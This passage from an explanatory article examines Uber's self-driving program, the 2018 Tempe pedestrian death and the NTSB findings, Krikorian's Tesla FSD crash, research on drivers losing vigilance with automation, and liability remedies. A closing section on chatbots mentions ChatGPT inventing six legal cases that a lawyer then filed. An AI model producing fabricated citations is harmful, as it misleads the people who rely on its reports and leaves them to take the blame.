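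Harris explained in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* how Waymo chose which disengagements to report. After a driver took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done alone, and it reported the event only if the car would have done something unsafe. Uber's closest equivalent is its figure of 200 miles between serious interventions, and on that comparison Waymo was about 25 times better. Waymo also calculated that nine of its 124 disengagements, or one every 71,000 miles, would have ended with the car hitting something. Compared with that figure, Waymo was about 350 times better, though Uber's drivers may have intervened in many cases that would not have ended in a collision. The companies also drove on different roads, so these ratios are rough, but Waymo was clearly far ahead.

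The figures support Krikorian's claim that Uber was trying to move too fast. If Uber had met Levandowski's January goal, a car driving 100 miles a day would have needed rescuing every other day, with nobody at the wheel to do it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who advised the federal government on automation, warned Anand against drawing conclusions from one week of data. He still thought a company would want "far better performance" before removing its safety drivers.

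Krikorian probably had real safety concerns, since colleagues had similar ones and the cars' performance justified them. It is much less certain that those concerns were his main reason for leaving. He blamed Kalanick for the pressure and did not mention Levandowski, who was setting the deadlines according to reports from the time. The two accounts are consistent if Kalanick applied the pressure through Levandowski, whom he had put in charge.

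### What happened to the program

Levandowski left Uber at the end of May 2017, and Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June. His successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, considered closing the self-driving program but decided it had long-term value, according to Business Insider. When Uber settled Waymo's lawsuit, Khosrowshahi wrote that the Otto purchase "could and should have been handled differently".

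Kalanick's argument persisted after he left Uber. In September 2020, while Uber was deciding whether to keep building its own car, BNN Bloomberg (2020) still called the decision "existential" because a company with its own driverless fleet could take Uber's customers.

Uber gave up the program that December and handed the division to Aurora, a self-driving company led by Chris Urmson, a veteran of Google's project. Uber also gave Aurora $400 million and received a 26 percent stake in return, according to Tech Brew's *Uber divests future tech bets* (2020). The deal valued the division at about $4 billion, 45 percent less than the year before, when outside investors put in $1 billion.

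Uber returned to self-driving cars as a platform for other companies' vehicles. It began working with Waymo in Phoenix in 2023 and later expanded the partnership to cities including Atlanta and Austin, according to Everything-PR, a public relations site. Uber had lost the race that Kalanick said it had to win, and it survived partly because Waymo, the leader, was willing to share its cars. But Waymo also runs its own taxi service, so Uber now depends on a company that could become the competitor Kalanick feared.

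## Whether people can supervise a car that almost never fails

In 2016 Krikorian told Aupperlee how Uber prepared its safety drivers to catch the car's mistakes. Some had driven for Uber, and others had worked in bars, hotels or real estate. They spent a lot of time on the company's test track in Hazelwood, a Pittsburgh neighborhood, learning how the car worked and reacted, and learning to trust it. If the car ahead braked hard, they would know Uber's car would stop, "so they won't panic".

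This training made sense because a nervous driver who grabs the wheel unnecessarily can cause a crash. Uber's drivers were also unlikely to trust the car too much at the time, since they had to take over about once a mile. The danger of trusting it too much grows when drivers rarely have to intervene.

### The Tempe death

On the night of March 18, 2018, about a year after Krikorian left, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

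| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
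| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

As Krikorian had explained in 2016, the car's predictions depended on an object's category. In Tempe, each time the software changed Herzberg's category, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

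Uber suppressed hard braking for a second because it worried about false alarms. The pause gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. Afterward, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and by then braking could not. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research center restaged the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

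The operator was therefore the last protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The agency named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

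Her training resembled the program Krikorian had described. It lasted at least three weeks and included practice on a closed course with motorized pedestrian dummies. The NTSB found that neither her driving experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor. Track practice can teach people how to respond to a hazard, but it does little to keep them watching on the second lap of an 11-mile loop that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times.

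Uber had also made the job harder in September and October 2017 by going from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record events on a tablet. One engineer told Business Insider that this was like drivers "watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time". A lead safety driver complained about the change, among other things, in an email to the head of the division a few days before Herzberg died.

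Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. The division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. Uber later restored the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

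These findings describe the division in 2018. Krikorian had left before Uber removed the second operator.

### Krikorian's crash and his argument

In fall 2025 Krikorian was driving his children through residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area with Tesla's Full Self-Driving on. By his account, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other during a turn, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a concrete wall. He had a concussion, and his children were unhurt. Krikorian (2026) described the crash in *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, which *The Atlantic* published online on March 17 and in its April issue. His memory of it is hazy, so he relied partly on what one of his sons saw.

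Krikorian wrote that he did not know enough to say Tesla's technology had crashed the car. Electrek and Carscoops both left out this caveat, and Electrek wrote that "FSD [Full Self-Driving] still got him". The omission matters because his own steering may have contributed to the crash. The published account does not show whether the car would have completed the turn if he had left it alone.

Krikorian argued that a self-driving car is dangerous when it still fails occasionally but works so well that watching it feels pointless. A car that fails often keeps its driver alert, he reasoned, and a perfect car needs no supervision. Psychologists call the loss of attention that comes from watching a reliable system the vigilance decrement. Krikorian had first used Full Self-Driving on highways, then tried it on local roads, and it became a habit. He added that even a driver who notices a problem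 and grabs the wheel immediately needs time to understand what has gone wrong.

A driver who fails to supervise the car takes the blame. Krikorian described this with a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls the human's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison, the human absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails. Krikorian's name was on the insurance report after his own crash.

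He also objected that Tesla holds most of the evidence. Its cars record where drivers put their hands, how fast they react and whether they watch the road. Tesla has cited such records to blame drivers after crashes, while some drivers say they received only fragments of their own data. In a Florida wrongful-death case, Tesla said it did not have key data, and the plaintiffs hired a hacker who recovered it from the car. Tesla later said that it had overlooked the data on its servers. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had tried to hide the data.

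Krikorian's crash fits only part of his theory. He had his hands on the wheel, noticed that something was wrong and acted, so the crash is a better example of the delay in understanding than of a failure to watch. The operator in Tempe is also an imperfect example, because she chose to stream a show rather than drifting off while trying to pay attention. The NTSB, however, regarded such long distraction as a typical result of relying on automation.

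### The studies behind his numbers

Krikorian said, citing an IIHS study, that drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control, which controls a car's speed and following distance but does not steer. The figure probably comes from the original version of the research reported in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). Twenty volunteers drove research cars for a month, and ten of them had Range Rover Evoques with adaptive cruise control. IIHS reported that the Evoque drivers became substantially more likely to look at or pick up a phone while using the system, but did not text more.

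IIHS later found errors in the data from the other ten volunteers, who drove Volvos. It corrected those figures and removed the Evoque results from the paper because they had not gone through the same checks. *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) appears to be the separate Evoque analysis, published later. Drivers became more likely to take their hands off the wheel or use electronics, a combined measure that rose more with cruise control than without it. But handling a phone became more common only when they drove manually. Krikorian's sixfold figure is therefore weak evidence.

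The Volvo results support him better because those cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steered. According to the corrected figures, after a month of using it, drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged as at the start and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found no such increase over manual driving when the same people used cruise control alone.

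Ten drivers is a small sample, and a 17-fold increase can start from a very low rate. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied 29 Volvo drivers in three groups. Drivers in every group had both hands off the wheel for less than 1 percent of their highway driving. But in the second half of the month, drivers were again more likely to be distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist than without it. This behavior increased over the month in two groups and was high throughout in the third. The researchers measured behavior on highways, not crashes, so their results do not show how much danger the distraction caused.

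Krikorian also wrote that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after an automated system returns control to them. He did not name the research, and the figure does not quite fit his own crash. The blog post *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) distinguishes in its comments between a computer handing over control and a human seizing it. Krikorian seized control, so he first had to notice the problem without an alarm. But someone who is already watching the road should need much less than five seconds.

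A car traveling at 40 mph covers about 59 feet per second, or 293 feet in five seconds and 469 feet in eight. In Tempe, the radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when a car at 40 mph would have been 329 feet away. If an alarm had sounded then, a driver who needed five seconds to re-engage would have had 35 feet left for braking and, with the braking force available at the site, would have hit her at about 25 mph. A driver who needed eight seconds would not have braked before impact.

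Krikorian described the 5.6 seconds as warning time, but that warning was available only to the software. The alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, when a car at 40 mph is 12 feet away, so the operator's best chance of avoiding the crash was to be watching the road already.

### The case for supervised driving

A distracted driver with a good automated system could still be safer than an attentive driver without one. Suppose a person driving alone mishandles one hazard in 1,000. An automated system mishandles one in 100, and its inattentive supervisor misses one in 20 of those errors. Together they mishandle one hazard in 2,000, half as many as the person alone. If the supervisor instead misses one error in five, they mishandle one hazard in 500, twice as many as the person alone. The vigilance decrement alone does not show which case is closer to reality.

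Tesla can also point out that it warns drivers not to become complacent. Tesla says cars with Full Self-Driving travel millions of miles between serious incidents, and Krikorian accepted that the system works almost all the time. But this record reflects both the software and the drivers supervising it, as Uber's "no injuries" record did. To show that the system makes driving safer, Tesla would have to compare people using it with similar people driving similar cars on the same roads without it.

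IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* cited insurance claims and other research indicating that adaptive cruise control may reduce crashes, partly because it keeps a longer following distance than most people do. The evidence is less favorable for systems that also steer. Jessica Jermakian, who oversees vehicle research at IIHS, said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute did not see a benefit from such systems and that drivers were more likely to be distracted while using them. That does not prove the systems cause more crashes, and Jermakian was speaking of cruise control with lane centering, which is simpler than a system that makes turns on city streets.

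New users may even pay more attention than usual. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* found in an experiment that drivers had a higher mental workload with Level 2 automation than without it, which suggests that they were watching the system closely. After six to eight weeks of practice, they paid less attention, at least on easy roads. A short test drive could therefore make supervision look more reliable than it is.

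The strongest evidence for combining people with machines comes from cars in which the person drives and the computer monitors the road. Reagan and colleagues noted that cars with crash-avoidance systems repeatedly have better crash records than cars without them. A computer doesn't get bored, even if it monitors the road for years before it needs to brake, but Level 2 automation gives the monitoring to the human.

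### Monitoring, liability or no supervisor

Better monitoring would be the least disruptive remedy. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month with Autopilot, the company's more basic Level 2 system. The car checked for hands on the wheel by sensing a slight turning force. If it sensed none, it flashed a message, then sounded tones, and finally slowed down and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip.

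The drivers received 3,858 reminders and 16 of these lockouts. Over the month they responded faster and let fewer warnings escalate, but they also spent more time looking away and doing other things. In effect, they learned how long they could ignore the road. These cars did not use their driver-facing cameras to monitor attention. Krikorian already had his hands on the wheel, and while cameras can detect a driver looking at a phone, no system can tell what someone with eyes on the road is thinking.

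Krikorian proposed that companies share the cost when their products encourage complacency. Drivers of Level 2 cars remain responsible, but in 2025 the jury in the Florida case found Tesla partly liable and awarded the plaintiffs $243 million. Krikorian called it the first major verdict to hold the company accountable. The same year, a California judge found that the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" was "unambiguously false". In March 2026, NHTSA was still investigating more than 80 Full Self-Driving incidents, in an inquiry covering 2.88 million vehicles, according to Electrek.

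As a precedent, Krikorian cited a July 2025 promise by the Chinese carmaker BYD to pay for damage from crashes involving its self-parking feature, without a claim on the driver's insurance. The promise shows that a carmaker can choose to accept liability, but parking is an easy case because cars move slowly and most of the damage is to metal. Paying for high-speed crashes would cost far more and could lead to disputes over whether the driver had ignored a warning.

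Dividing liability between the driver and the company makes more sense than making the company pay for everything, which could weaken the driver's reason to stay attentive. Shared liability would still give companies a financial reason to improve monitoring and to disable their systems on roads the systems handle badly. It would work only if both sides had access to the car's data.

Google chose to remove the human supervisor. According to *The Handoff Problem (Updated)*, Google lent self-driving cars to employees for their commutes about 12 years ago and filmed them climbing into the back seat and, in one case, out of a window. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said it was hard for people to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". Waymo's driverless cars instead find a safe place to stop and get advice from remote staff. Their injury record is much better than that of human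 drivers in the same areas.

This solution limits where a car can go, because Waymo maps its routes in detail first. Tesla would also find it difficult to copy. According to an estimate in the blog post, Tesla would need almost 2,000 remote workers on duty to support its 1.1 million Full Self-Driving customers, compared with about 70 at Waymo. That estimate depends on a guess that Tesla's customers use the system 5 percent as intensively as Waymo uses its cars.

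Carscoops suggested that a stage of imperfect automation may be unavoidable, because the technology has to operate in the real world to improve. Uber and Waymo both went through that stage with paid safety drivers, so a company can gain experience on public roads without making its customers supervise the cars.

### Chatbots

Krikorian extended his argument to chatbots, which he said lead people to stop checking the answers. A user reads the output carefully in the first week and pastes it unread by the third. He cited a New York lawyer whom a court sanctioned in 2023 for submitting six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Chatbot users, like drivers supervising a self-driving car, come to trust the system and take the blame when it fails, as the lawyer did. The comparison is weaker on timing, because a lawyer can look up a citation before filing it, while a driver may have only a second to act.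 But Krikorian noted that a false sentence, unlike a car crash, can go unnoticed for months.

### Trust in 2016 and 2026

Krikorian taught safety drivers to trust the car in 2016, and ten years later he warned about machines that condition people to trust them. The two positions are compatible if trust means knowing accurately what the car can do. A driver who knows that the car brakes reliably behind other vehicles can ignore false scares and concentrate on situations it handles badly. Krikorian instead described coming to expect, over three years, that his car would cope in general.

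In the 2024 Volvo study, the researchers emphasized Pilot Assist's limits when they introduced it to two groups, and its benefits when they introduced it to the third. Only the third group was highly distracted from the beginning. Its members also had newer software and qualified for the study under different rules on how much they drove, so the introduction may not have been the cause. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about training that builds confidence.

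Uber's safety drivers had advantages that a Tesla owner lacks. The company screened them, trained them for weeks, tested them and could fire them for using a phone. In Krikorian's pilot they also had a colleague in the next seat. But they drove the same loops for hours, and Business Insider reported that Uber's focus on miles driven without human help could make employees reluctant to take control. An owner doesn't face that pressure and usually drives for a shorter time, but nobody checks whether the owner understands the system.

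Krikorian's cars at Uber needed help too often to show that people could supervise an almost perfect car. By his own reasoning, the cars' frequent mistakes would have helped keep the drivers alert.
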